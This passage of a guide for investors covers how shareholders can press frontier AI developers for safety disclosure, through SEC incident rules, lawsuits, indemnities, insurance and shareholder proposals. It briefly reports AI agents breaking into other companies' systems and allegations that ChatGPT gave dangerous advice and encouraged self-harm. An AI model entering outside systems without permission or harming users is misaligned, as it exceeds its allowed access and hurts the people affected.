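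Google's delay distorted comparisons between companies. By the end of July, the public knew about breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, while Google had confirmed nothing similar. An investor who bought Alphabet shares in August because its safety record looked cleaner was relying on incomplete information.

The first of Anthropic's breaches happened before its system card of 9 June, but readers of the card could not have known about it, while buyers in the November offering could have. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, so investors should ask for updated totals rather than rely on the first count.

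The request covers the dates of the incident, its discovery and its disclosure so that shareholders can tell whether a long lag came from slow detection or slow disclosure. If 95 days of a 100-day lag came before discovery, the company's monitoring is weak, but if they came after it, managers chose to wait, perhaps because the victim needed time to repair its systems.

### The four-day rule for cyberattacks

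Listed companies already have to report material cybersecurity incidents on Form 8-K, under a rule the SEC (2023) adopted on 26 July 2023. The company describes the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business under a dedicated heading, Item 1.05. If it lacks some of these facts, it adds them later.

The company has four business days to file, counted from when it decides that the incident is material, not from when it discovers the incident. Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023) notes that it must make this decision "without unreasonable delay". Suppose a company discovers a breach on Monday 3 August and concludes on Monday 24 August that it is material. It can file on Friday 28 August, 25 days after the discovery, and still be on time if the three weeks of investigation were reasonable.

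Once the company has decided, it cannot delay the filing because of an ongoing investigation, as a legal note on JD Supra explains. The Attorney General can grant a delay of up to 30 days, and longer in extraordinary cases, if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. A late filing is not by itself securities fraud. The company need not publish technical details that would hinder its response.

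However, the rule would miss many accidents with AI agents, because it defines a cybersecurity incident as one that endangers the reporting company's own systems or the information on them. If a developer's agents break into another company's systems, the victim may have to file, but the developer probably does not unless the incident also compromised its own systems. The rule did not apply to OpenAI and Anthropic in the 2026 cases because they were private at the time. Alphabet was listed, but Item 1.05 would probably not have required a filing if the damage was to someone else's systems.

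The rule may not last. Five banking and securities groups petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind it, according to SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026). They argued that public filings conflict with confidential reports meant to protect critical infrastructure, and that companies struggle to tell mandatory filings from voluntary ones, according to LexBlog. The SEC is also reviewing its disclosure rules line by line to make materiality the only standard, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026).

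### The proposal to extend it to AI

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar 8-K item for AI. It defines an AI incident as a development arising from the use of AI that meaningfully affects the business. Examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts service, an error that forces a company to compensate customers, and the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on. A company would file after a change to a model only if the change materially affected its operations, customers, compliance or financial results.

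The proposal would also have the SEC start by explaining how its existing rules apply to AI. Companies would add a section to their annual 10-K on how they test and monitor AI, who oversees it and which outside suppliers they depend on. Standard computer-readable labels would make these disclosures easier to compare.

To show the need for this, the paper draws on 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings by 1,741 companies from November 2022 to September 2025. Of the 7,440 that could be classified by tone, 4,952 were positive and 1,367 negative. A small language model did the sorting, so the split is approximate. Most filings dealt with commercial deals and financial news, and few mentioned safety. This is decent evidence that companies use the form mainly for good news, but it does not show how many material incidents they left out, because the data contain only what companies filed.

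The largest companies made few of these filings over almost three years: Amazon made 14, Meta 12, Microsoft 10 and Alphabet 9. Few single events are material to companies of that size, so a new 8-K item might not lead to many more filings. Their shareholders would probably learn more from the yearly section.

Strauss and colleagues also wanted to bring private developers under the rules. Since 2012, a private company can generally have up to 2,000 registered shareholders before it must report publicly, up from 500. A fund that pools money from hundreds of people counts as one shareholder. They proposed counting the people behind each fund and capping private fundraising, for example at $1 billion. Anthropic has since listed its shares, but the problem remains for OpenAI.

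### Where the proposal falls short

The company would still decide what is material, which is hard to avoid because only the company knows the facts at first. But this creates a circular problem. An accident that nobody outside knows about may have no effect on sales, so managers can call it immaterial and keep it secret. Once a newspaper reports it, customers leave and it becomes material. The Supreme Court's test in *Basic* should prevent this, because it includes likely future effects as well as present ones. But managers who expect the accident to stay secret will judge those effects unlikely.

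Investors can narrow this discretion by asking the company to decide whether an incident is material within a fixed time of discovering it, such as 15 days, and to record its reasons. They can also ask it to disclose certain facts whether or not they are material, such as whether a model entered an outside system without permission. The SEC is moving toward more discretion, and its chairman supports a general qualifier that would let companies omit immaterial information even where a rule requires it, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC’s Atkins Says No-Action Policy Shift Yields Few Proxy Season Disruptions*.

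Near misses mostly fall outside the proposal because they have no meaningful effect on the business, but they are still informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one near miss in 100 becomes a serious breach, and that company A has 50 near misses a year while company B has 5. The chance of a year with no serious breach is about 61% for A and 95% for B. An investor who sees only serious breaches will often see none at either company and may need years to tell them apart, while the near-miss counts show the difference immediately.

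A company that monitors its models closely will find more near misses than one that does not, so investors need context to interpret a count, such as how many hours the company's agents worked that year and what share of that work it monitored. A rise from 20 to 40 near misses is good news if the company went from monitoring a quarter of the work to monitoring all of it, because the implied total fell from 80 to 40.

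A disclosure rule can also produce too many reports. After the cyber rule took effect, some companies used Item 1.05 for incidents they had not found material, and in May 2024 an SEC official asked them to report those under a voluntary heading. Over-reporting could be worse for AI incidents, because almost every large company now uses AI and models make small errors all the time.

Some of the warning signs in the proposal could add to the noise. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies watch for statistically significant changes in measures such as fraud detection or harmful output. A company that checks 100 independent measures a month at the usual 5% level should expect about five false alarms even if nothing has changed. Strauss and colleagues sensibly treat these signs as reasons to investigate, not as triggers for a filing.

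They also say that the cyber rule seems to have made reports faster and more comparable. The speed is valuable, but for frontier developers, a quarterly table of incidents by severity would capture more than an 8-K item based on materiality and give shareholders fewer filings to read. The 8-K is best kept for serious cases.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

Companies also face claims over what they told users. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own state court. The states accuse OpenAI of concealing certain risks and having inadequate safeguards, according to AFP's report in Daily Sabah. They allege that it marketed ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing its dangers, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). They say the chatbot gave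 dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and encouraged people to harm themselves or others.

No court has established any of this. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that no system is perfect, and that the company had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them with experts. OpenAI also said it would work with states on "realistic" AI policies.

The states want civil penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). They also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values. A court may well refuse such a broad order. If granted, the order could cost shareholders more than the penalties, because it would restrict the research behind future products.

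Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, and OpenAI faces dozens of private suits, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. The states rely mainly on consumer protection laws, so they do not have to show that OpenAI misled investors or that the risks were material to a share price. A safety claim too vague to support a securities suit could still be challenged under those laws.

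OpenAI will have to describe material lawsuits if it lists its shares. Listed companies can usually leave out a damages claim worth less than 10% of their current assets, meaning cash and whatever they expect to turn into cash within a year. At a company with $100 billion of current assets, that is $10 billion. A shareholder who wants to see smaller cases has to ask:

> For each type of harm attributed to the company's models, give the number of pending lawsuits and government investigations and the remedies sought. State the total the company paid and set aside for all these cases in the past year. Describe any demand that would restrict what the company may develop or sell.

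The request is for one total because a figure for each case would let the other side see how much the company expects to pay. Companies may also fear that a list of repairs will look like an admission of fault. In federal courts and most state courts, plaintiffs generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove negligence, but they can use the company's description of what went wrong. Lawyers will want to check that description closely.

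### Promises to customers

A contract can move the cost of an accident from the customer to the developer through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses or legal costs. In 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to defend certain business customers against copyright claims over their models' output, provided the customers met conditions such as not setting out to copy protected work. Investors also need to know who pays for other losses, such as when an agent deletes a customer's data or sends money to the wrong account.

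Developers limit that liability in their contracts, but the limits may not hold. Anthropic told investors that its caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over autonomous agents, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. It is not settled whether the law will treat an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else, or when an agent can bind the person who uses it. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has rejected the idea that agents "break loose" by themselves and suggested that developers or users would be liable, without saying how the two would share the cost.

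Even caps that hold can leave a large exposure if one fault hits many customers. Software contracts often cap claims at a year's fees. If Anthropic had that cap with every customer and they all claimed the full amount, it would owe a year's revenue, or about $67 billion at its third-quarter pace. That is an extreme case, but it shows why the total matters more than the cap in any one contract. A useful request would be:

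> State which losses the company promises to cover for customers, whether there is a cap, and whether losses caused by autonomous agents are included. Give the amount paid in the past year and the most the company could owe if one fault affected all customers of a model.

Companies can reasonably keep individual contracts confidential, because large customers negotiate their own terms. They could describe their standard terms and give a rounded total without revealing any individual contract.

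### What insurers will cover

Insurance may pay for little of the cost of a catastrophic AI incident. In its prospectus, Anthropic said that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to cover one. It called the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving", according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

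AI risks are hard to insure because many losses could come at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss. Its expected cost is $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, claims will almost never exceed $200 million in a year. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and one fault hits them together, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $10 billion and otherwise pays nothing. It needs far more capital to cover the second case, and it has little past data for estimating the 1%.

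The only reported figure for a developer's insurance cover is small and a year old. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, although sources disputed the amount, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors that year was five times as large. Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, said that insurers lacked the capacity to cover model providers and could not afford one provider's mistake causing losses everywhere at once.

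OpenAI also considered setting aside investors' money for claims, or creating a "captive", an insurance company it would own, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits*. Either can be sensible, but shareholders would bear most of the risk. An investor who reads that a company is "insured through a captive" should ask how much of the risk the captive has passed to outside insurers.

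Insurers are also rewriting the policies that developers' customers hold. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion lets an insurer add it to policies, but insurers have used few of them so far. An exclusion of claims "for" AI output is fairly narrow, while an exclusion of any claim "arising out of" AI output could apply to losses in which AI played a minor part.

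Dedicated AI insurance policies can fill some of the gaps, but they also have limits. Some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, though developers replace their models every few months. Others exclude systems that the policyholder cannot explain, which could rule out most frontier models. Older exclusions for cyberattacks or professional services may also apply to AI claims.

The customers' exclusions matter to a developer's shareholders because customers who lose their cover have more reason to demand indemnities from the developer, or to sue it. A company can therefore become more exposed without any change in its own insurance. Investors could ask:

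> What is the total insurance limit for claims arising from the company's models, per event and per year, and how much does the company pay before insurance applies? Do the policies exclude losses caused by autonomous agents, misuse by third parties or one fault affecting many customers? Has any insurer refused cover or added an exclusion in the past year? How much of the cover comes from a captive (an insurer the company owns)?

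The question about whether insurers have refused coverage may be the most revealing, because an insurer that declines has studied the risk with its own money at stake. But it may have declined only because it lacked data, so investors should also ask why.

Companies often object that publishing their insurance limit would help plaintiffs decide how much to demand. This objection has some merit before a suit begins, but defendants in federal court normally have to show plaintiffs any insurance policy that might pay the claim early in the case, so plaintiffs will usually learn the limit anyway. A company that still prefers not to publish its limit could give a range, or say whether its insurance would pay more or less than half of the largest loss it has modelled.

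## How to put the request and what companies reply

A pension fund, a bank about to lend money and a person with 20 shares can all ask a frontier developer how it decides to release a model, but they have different ways of pressing for an answer. Some of these have deadlines months before the annual meeting.

### Eight ways to ask

| Channel | Who can use it | Cost | Timing | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
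| Private meeting | Anyone the company agrees to see, usually large holders | Staff time | Any time, ideally in autumn | The company can refuse |
| Public letter | Anyone | Very low | Any time | Publicity |
| Letter before an offering | Mainly possible buyers and public officials | Low | Before the company sets the price | Strong only if the writer might place a large order |
| Letter to underwriters or the SEC | Anyone | Low | Before the registration statement takes effect | Banks share liability for the prospectus; the SEC can ask for changes |
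| Shareholder proposal | Holders of a modest number of voting shares for one to three years | Some days of work, more if the company resists | About four months before the company sends out its proxy statement | A vote, usually advisory |
| Vote against a director | Any holder of voting shares | Almost nothing | Annual meeting | Embarrassing, occasionally decisive |
| Inspection of records | Shareholders of a Delaware company with a proper purpose | Lawyers, often a court case | Any time | A court can enforce it |
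| Contract terms | Private investors and lenders | Bargaining power | Before they hand over the money | Binding, but only the signatories benefit |

Most investors should ask privately first, because a company that finds the request reasonable may simply grant it. The largest fund managers have become more cautious about asking. An investor that owns more than 5% of a company can file a short ownership report only if it isn't trying to influence control of the company. In February 2025, SEC staff revised their guidance, casting doubt on whether an investor who presses management still qualifies, and many index managers changed how they talk to companies, according to EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Smaller funds now have more freedom to ask than the managers with the most votes.

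A company can also decline to meet. In April 2026, 42 organisations and 14 individuals, who together managed $1.15 trillion and owned about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, asked Alphabet to discuss how governments use its technology for surveillance. One of the investors, Boston Common, told Reuters that Alphabet had passed up "plenty of chances" to talk.

Inspecting company records suits a narrow set of cases. The shareholder sends a sworn written demand that states the purpose of the inspection, and can go to court if the company refuses or does not answer within five business days. A shareholder who suspects wrongdoing must show a credible basis for the suspicion. Evidence that the company released a model in breach of its own safety framework might be enough, but mere curiosity about a system card would not.

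Lenders and private investors can get the firmest promises. Castanedo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO launch shifts towards mid-October* that before its listing Anthropic sought a $15 billion revolving credit facility, a loan it could draw on and repay as needed. A bank making such a loan can require the borrower to report any suspension of a major model within days, and can stop lending if the borrower doesn't. OpenAI's private investors could ask for similar terms. But the reports would normally go only to those who signed the agreement, so public shareholders would gain little from them directly.

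A vote against a director is the easiest formal protest, and a company cannot exclude it from the ballot. At Alphabet, a nominee who fails to win a majority must offer to resign. John Hennessy, who chairs the board's governance committee, won 85% of the votes in 2026 but only an estimated 54% of those cast by outside shareholders, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). This protest would achieve less at Anthropic, where the Trust and the founders choose the directors between them.

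### A shareholder proposal from start to finish

SEC Rule 14a-8 lets a shareholder put a proposal in the company's proxy statement, so the company pays to send it to every voter. The SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds Under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2020) last revised the rule's main conditions.

A shareholder making a proposal must have held voting shares worth at least $25,000 for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three, and must keep them until the meeting. Shareholders cannot combine their holdings to qualify. Owners of Alphabet's Class C shares, which carry no votes, cannot file. At the 3 December price, $25,000 is about 207 Anthropic shares. Anyone who bought in the offering will not have held them for a year until November 2027, so the 2028 annual meeting is the earliest they can file for.

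Each person may submit one proposal per meeting. The proposal can be up to 500 words, including the supporting arguments, and the proposer must offer times to discuss it with the company. The deadline is normally 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement. Alphabet filed its last one on 24 April 2026, so its next deadline is about 25 December. The exact date is in the proxy statement.

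The company can then print the proposal with a statement of opposition, negotiate a withdrawal or try to exclude it. The grounds for exclusion most likely to affect an AI proposal are that it:

- tries to bind the board on a matter that state law leaves to directors;
- deals with ordinary business, including by micromanaging the company;
- concerns a part of the business too small to matter;
- contains materially false or misleading statements;
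- asks for something the company has "already substantially implemented";
- repeats another shareholder's proposal for the same meeting;
- covers the same subject as an earlier proposal that won too few votes.

EIN Presswire's *SEC Withdraws Gensler-Era Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2025) reports that the SEC dropped a plan that would have made exclusion harder by narrowing the last three grounds.

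The last ground applies if shareholders voted on the subject in the past five years, most recently within the past three. Support in the latest vote must then have reached 5% if there was one vote in those five years, 15% if there were two, and 25% if there were three or more. Insiders' votes count toward these percentages.

A proposal can succeed without a vote. If the company agrees to publish what the proposer wants, the proposer usually withdraws it, so an investor should decide beforehand what it would accept.

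### The SEC steps back

For decades, a company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal asked SEC staff whether they agreed. The staff's answer did not bind a court, but both sides usually followed it. On 17 November 2025 the staff said that for the 2026 season they would give views only on whether state law allowed a proposal. A company could still get a letter saying the staff would not object if it declared that it had a "reasonable basis" for exclusion, according to Jones Day's *SEC Upends No-Action Letter Review Process For 2026 Proxy Season* (2025). On 14 August 2026 the staff stopped answering altogether, as National Law Review's *SEC Staff Updates Policies on Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reported.

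Mondaq's *From No-Action To No Response* (2026) notes that a company must still send its reasons for excluding a proposal to the SEC and the proposer at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement. If Alphabet files on 24 April again, it must send them by 3 February. A proposer who disagrees then has to persuade the company or sue. Few small investors can afford a lawsuit, but EIN Presswire reported that the threat of litigation weighed on many companies in 2026, and that they did not seem to exclude proposals at a materially higher rate.

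Amazon's ballot changed more than most companies' did. In 2025 it tried to exclude 12 proposals. SEC staff agreed that it could exclude five, the proposers withdrew three, and shareholders voted on the other four. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). These are small numbers from one company, and some of the seven might have failed under the old system too.

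Shareholders also submitted 17% fewer proposals to American companies in 2026, about 789 compared with 951 in 2025. The staff's withdrawal may be one cause, but proposals on environmental and social subjects were already declining.

On 16 September 2026, the SEC proposed rescinding Rule 14a-8 and leaving shareholder proposals to state law and each company's own documents, in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), release 34-106383. It argues mainly that Congress never gave it the power to decide what shareholders may put to a vote. The SEC answers the objection that the rule dates from 1942 by saying that "longevity is not a substitute for legal authority", a passage quoted in National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026).

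It also argues, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026), that proposals take up management time, rarely win and often serve as bargaining chips, since proposers withdraw so many of them. The point about management time is fair, and only about 7% of the proposals that shareholders voted on in 2026 won a majority. The withdrawals are weaker evidence against the rule, because a proposer who withdraws after the company agrees to publish something has got what it wanted with little effort from anyone.

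Without the rule, a shareholder could still raise a matter at the meeting under the company's bylaws, but the company would usually not have to print it, so the shareholder would need to send its own materials to other investors. A linked change would weaken even that route. At present, if a proposer has sent materials to enough shareholders to pass its proposal, the company cannot use its discretion to vote against the proposal on behalf of people who returned the company's voting card. The change would let the company do so unless those people had ticked a box to prevent it, and many of them will probably not notice the box.

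Investor advocates fear a "race to the bottom" among states, according to Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, is an early example. Since 2025, it has let listed companies based there accept proposals only from shareholders who hold at least $1 million or 3% of the voting shares and who solicit holders of two-thirds of the votes.

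Public comments on the SEC's plan closed on 20 November. Two days earlier, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026) said that the SEC would probably adopt the plan, since Republican appointees hold all its seats, and that lawsuits might follow. Rule 14a-8 remains in force until a final version of the plan takes effect. Investors are still using the rule to ask what return companies earn on their AI spending. On 30 November, SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* listed new proposals of this kind at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. But the rule may be rescinded before people who bought Anthropic shares in its offering qualify to use it.

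### What the 2026 votes show

On 5 June 2026, Alphabet's shareholders rejected all ten shareholder proposals. The proposal to add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter won 3.73% of the vote, and one on how the company oversees the data it uses to train AI won 12.21%. Glass Lewis reported that a proposal on AI data won 10.2% at Meta.

These totals say little about outside investors, because insiders at both companies hold most of the votes. If the company does not publish results by share class, a reader can estimate outside support by assuming that every insider voted against:

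outside support = *F* / (*V* − *I*)

Here *F* is the number of votes for the proposal, *V* is all votes cast, including abstentions, and *I* is the number held by insiders. In the Alphabet vote on AI data, *F* was 1.51 billion, *V* was 12.37 billion, and *I*, the votes of the founders' special Class B shares, was 8.36 billion. Outside support was 1.51 / (12.37 − 8.36), or about 38%.

| Alphabet proposal, 2026 | Official result | Estimated outside support |
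| --- | --- | --- |
| One vote for every share | 31.10% | 95.9% |
| Oversight of AI training data | 12.21% | 37.6% |
| AI-generated misinformation | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| Governance of data privacy | 6.01% | 18.5% |
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.73% | 11.5% |
| Water use in AI development | 1.50% | 4.6% |

A common mistake is to use insiders' share of all eligible votes (58.9% at Alphabet) instead of their share of votes cast (67.6%). That would put outside support on AI data at only 30%.

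The estimate depends on the assumption about insiders. Directors and senior officers hold 92% of Class B. In the unlikely case that all other Class B holders voted for the AI data proposal, support among ordinary shareholders would have been about 21%, the low end of the range. At Meta, the founder controls 60.8% of all votes. Outside support for the data proposal there was about 26% if all votes were cast, and about 31% if 90% were.

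Insiders' votes also make it harder to bring a proposal back. At Alphabet's 2026 turnout, the three resubmission thresholds required the following outside support:

| Votes on the subject in five years | Official support needed | Outside support needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 5% | 15% |
| Two | 15% | 46% |
| Three or more | 25% | 77% |

The AI data proposal won 12.31% of the vote in 2025 and 12.21% in 2026, so Alphabet could exclude it in 2027. That is true even though well over a third of outside votes probably supported it. The charter proposal missed even the lowest threshold. An investor who wants to raise either subject next year needs a materially different proposal or another channel.

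Outside shareholders were still not enthusiastic about most AI proposals. Average support at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The companies' share classes barely changed, so share classes cannot explain the fall. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, thinks shareholders are reluctant to override a board unless the proposer has found a clear problem and a sensible remedy. It adds that some may think audit committees already have too much to do. Requests for information about training data and misinformation did better than the proposal to change the charter, which fits that reading. But asking for a report does not guarantee support, since a request for one on water use won only 1.5%.

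### The letters before Anthropic's offering

Investors can ask a company that is about to go public for changes that would be nearly impossible to obtain later. In May 2026, Levine wrote to SpaceX jointly with New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli and Marcie Frost, who runs California's public employees' pension fund. Together their funds managed more than $1 trillion, according to NYC Comptroller (2026).

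They wanted one vote per share or an end date for the extra votes, a mostly independent board with a separate chair and chief executive, no forced arbitration of shareholders' claims, and independent review of deals with Musk's other companies. Public Personnel Law (2026) reported that they also asked for a meeting. SpaceX could have granted any one of these requests without the others, and outsiders could have checked whether it had.

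Levine's letter to Anthropic, which became public on 15 October, was less specific in its main demand. He urged the company to pause the offering until it had fully addressed its safety and security risks. He also cited Dario Amodei's own call for a slower pace, arguing that prudence should extend to "the timing of an IPO", according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

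The argument was good, but the demand was hard to meet. No developer can show that it has fully addressed the risks of frontier AI, so Anthropic could not have known when Levine would be satisfied. His funds' small stake, held through private equity, also gave him little bargaining power.

Six state officials asked for delay analyses in a separate letter. A company could supply the analyses without postponing anything, so the request is easier to grant and refusing it is harder to defend.

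On 21 October, SOC Investment Group, which works with union-linked pension funds, urged Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley to postpone the offering. On 10 November it urged prospective investors to be cautious. The underwriters share liability for the prospectus, but they also stood to earn more than half a billion dollars in fees, Khaleej Times reported. A bank that withdrew could expect one of the other 21 to take its place.

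The offering, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, went ahead on 18 November. Its timing had been in doubt two weeks earlier. The Business Times' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* reported that potential investors blamed a fall in technology shares and a disagreement over price, and it did not list a letter among the reasons.

Many large investors wanted Anthropic's shares. MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* reports that Capital Group, Coatue and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, helped lead an earlier private funding round, which Baillie Gifford, Blackstone and T. Rowe Price also joined. These investors may still have considered safety and thought the disclosures good enough or the price low enough to cover the risk.

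Prospective buyers had the bargaining power that Levine lacked, since Anthropic needed their money. According to The Business Times, they used it to press for a lower valuation and were waiting for October's revenue figure. They could also have pressed for a commitment to publish release conditions. A single fund would have risked losing its allocation, because others wanted far more shares than Anthropic was selling, but Anthropic would have found it harder to ignore several large funds asking together.

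Investors who want to influence an offering need to prepare early. An investor who waited for Anthropic's public prospectus had only 23 days to read it, write a letter and get a reply before the company set its price.

Investors can also send a request to the SEC. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) reports that Montana's attorney general and nine others asked the agency in May to vet OpenAI's future filings for conflicts between Sam Altman's personal investments and the company's business, and warned that state pension funds would be "forced buyers". A request to the SEC works best when the rules already require a company to disclose the fact in question. The agency can demand a missing fact about a conflict of interest, but no rule lets it demand a better safety test.

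### One request, drafted twice

Suppose an investor wants to know whether safety tests ever change Google's release decisions. A first draft of a shareholder proposal might read:

> Resolved: Alphabet must stop gambling with humanity. Within 30 days it shall publish every safety test of every Gemini model, including all questions and answers. It shall wait 90 days after testing before any release, and dismiss any executive who ignores a warning.

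Alphabet would have several grounds for excluding this proposal. "Must" and "shall" are worded to bind the board, and the 90-day wait and the dismissals are decisions for management. Publishing the test questions would spoil the tests. The first sentence is an accusation that nobody can check, and it would put off fund managers who might otherwise vote in favour. Even if Alphabet complied fully, shareholders would not learn who decides on a release.

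A better version is:

> **Resolved:** Shareholders request that Alphabet's board publish each year, at reasonable cost and omitting proprietary information, a report on how safety tests affect the release of the company's most capable AI models. For each such model released in the past year, the report should state whether any test result reached a threshold in the company's safety framework, who approved the release, and whether the company waived or changed a release condition. The report may refer to documents the company already publishes, and should state what kind of information it omits and why. **Supporting statement:** Google Search and Google Cloud, which both use these models, brought in about 70% of Alphabet's revenue in 2025. In September 2026 Google confirmed that its AI had played a part in a breach in May, so shareholders lacked information relevant to its safety record all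 summer. The report would show whether safety tests change decisions. The company would still choose its tests, thresholds and release dates.

This version uses fewer than 200 of the 500 words, so the investor has room to answer objections it expects from the board. The request is for facts about past decisions, which the company already has. The supporting statement ties the request to revenue and to a specific event, which gives a fund manager with no strong view on AI a reason to vote for it.

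### A template for longer requests

A letter has no word limit, so an investor can raise more topics. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that several large technology companies helped to found, has published draft recommendations on what companies in any industry should tell investors about AI. Its *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* says the recommendations build on existing reporting standards instead of adding a new one. That helps an investor answer a company that objects to extra paperwork.

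The announcement describes several things investors need to understand. An investor could use them as headings and fill in questions for a frontier developer:

| What investors need to understand | A question for a frontier developer |
| --- | --- |
| How AI risks and opportunities affect operations, products and suppliers | How much revenue depends on the newest model, and what would a delay cost? |
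| How the company oversees and manages them | Which committee sees test results before a release, and who can stop it? |
| Its strategy, including challenges and advantages | Would a competitor's release lead the company to loosen its own conditions? |
| How its approach compares with competitors' | How many days did outside evaluators have with each model, and with what access? |

The general headings need these additions because a bank or a retailer could answer them fully without mentioning dangerous capabilities. The partnership treats system cards and incident reports as separate tools for other readers. A letter to a frontier developer should refer to those documents and ask about what they leave out.

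### Three common replies

In seven of its ten objections in 2026, Alphabet argued that its existing reports or arrangements were enough. It called the report on data privacy "duplicative and an ineffective use of our resources". Companies also often say that a request micromanages them or would reveal proprietary information. An investor can answer all three in the request itself:

| Reply | When it is fair | Wording that meets it |
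| --- | --- | --- |
| "Duplicative" | The company has published the same facts about the same models | "For each item, publish the answer or give the page where it already appears." |
| "Micromanagement" | The request sets methods, dates or staffing | "We ask what the company decided and who decided it. We do not ask it to change any test, threshold or release date." |
| "Proprietary" | The answer would help a competitor or an attacker | "Omit trade secrets, test questions and attack methods. For each omission, say what kind of information is missing and whether an outside evaluator has seen it." |

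Companies that call a request "duplicative" often confuse a policy with a record of what happened. A company may have described its oversight at length without saying whether anyone used it last year. Alphabet opposed the charter proposal partly on the grounds that it had a new Risk and Compliance Committee, which met once in 2025. An investor could accept that the committee exists and ask how often it has met since then and whether it discussed dangerous capabilities.

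The objection that a request micromanages the company is harder to avoid, because precision makes a request more useful to shareholders but also easier to attack. The best compromise is to ask for precise facts without dictating management decisions. For example, investors can ask how many days outside testers had, but a request to give testers at least 30 days would take a decision away from managers. An investor who believes the company should allow 30 days can say so in a letter, because the exclusion rules don't apply to letters.

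When a company says the requested information is proprietary, it may be right about some of it. The investor should then ask for the rest instead of defending every item. If the company will not even say what kind of information it is withholding, the investor can publish both the request and the reply, file a shareholder proposal before the deadline, and vote against the chair of the responsible committee.

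## How to judge the answer

Warnings about AI have become common in company filings, but investors can learn little from many of them. Two studies of SEC filings illustrate this, one by examining what companies write about AI risks and the other by comparing their warnings with what later went wrong.

### What companies write, and what then happens

For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% in the reports for 2020 to 43% in those for 2024. The researchers checked 385 matches by hand and found only two that had nothing to do with AI.

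They then closely read what 50 companies wrote about AI: the ten largest listed American technology companies, 20 picked at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI as a risk without describing it as part of their business. The average report had 11 sentences on legal risks, 8 on competition and 5 on harm to society, such as fraud or bias. None of the reports mentioned dangerous capabilities, although the ten technology companies included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Much of the wording was generic. For example, Meta wrote that "there can be no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products", which any company could say about any technology.

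The study is strong evidence that the warnings have spread, but weaker evidence that they are empty. Fifty companies is a small sample, and the researchers had no systematic measure of boilerplate.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared the warnings in company filings with actual AI incidents. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Language models sorted every incident and warning into 24 types of risk, and their labels closely matched a person's on samples of 100. For the 1,901 incidents in which a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event, the researchers checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next report.

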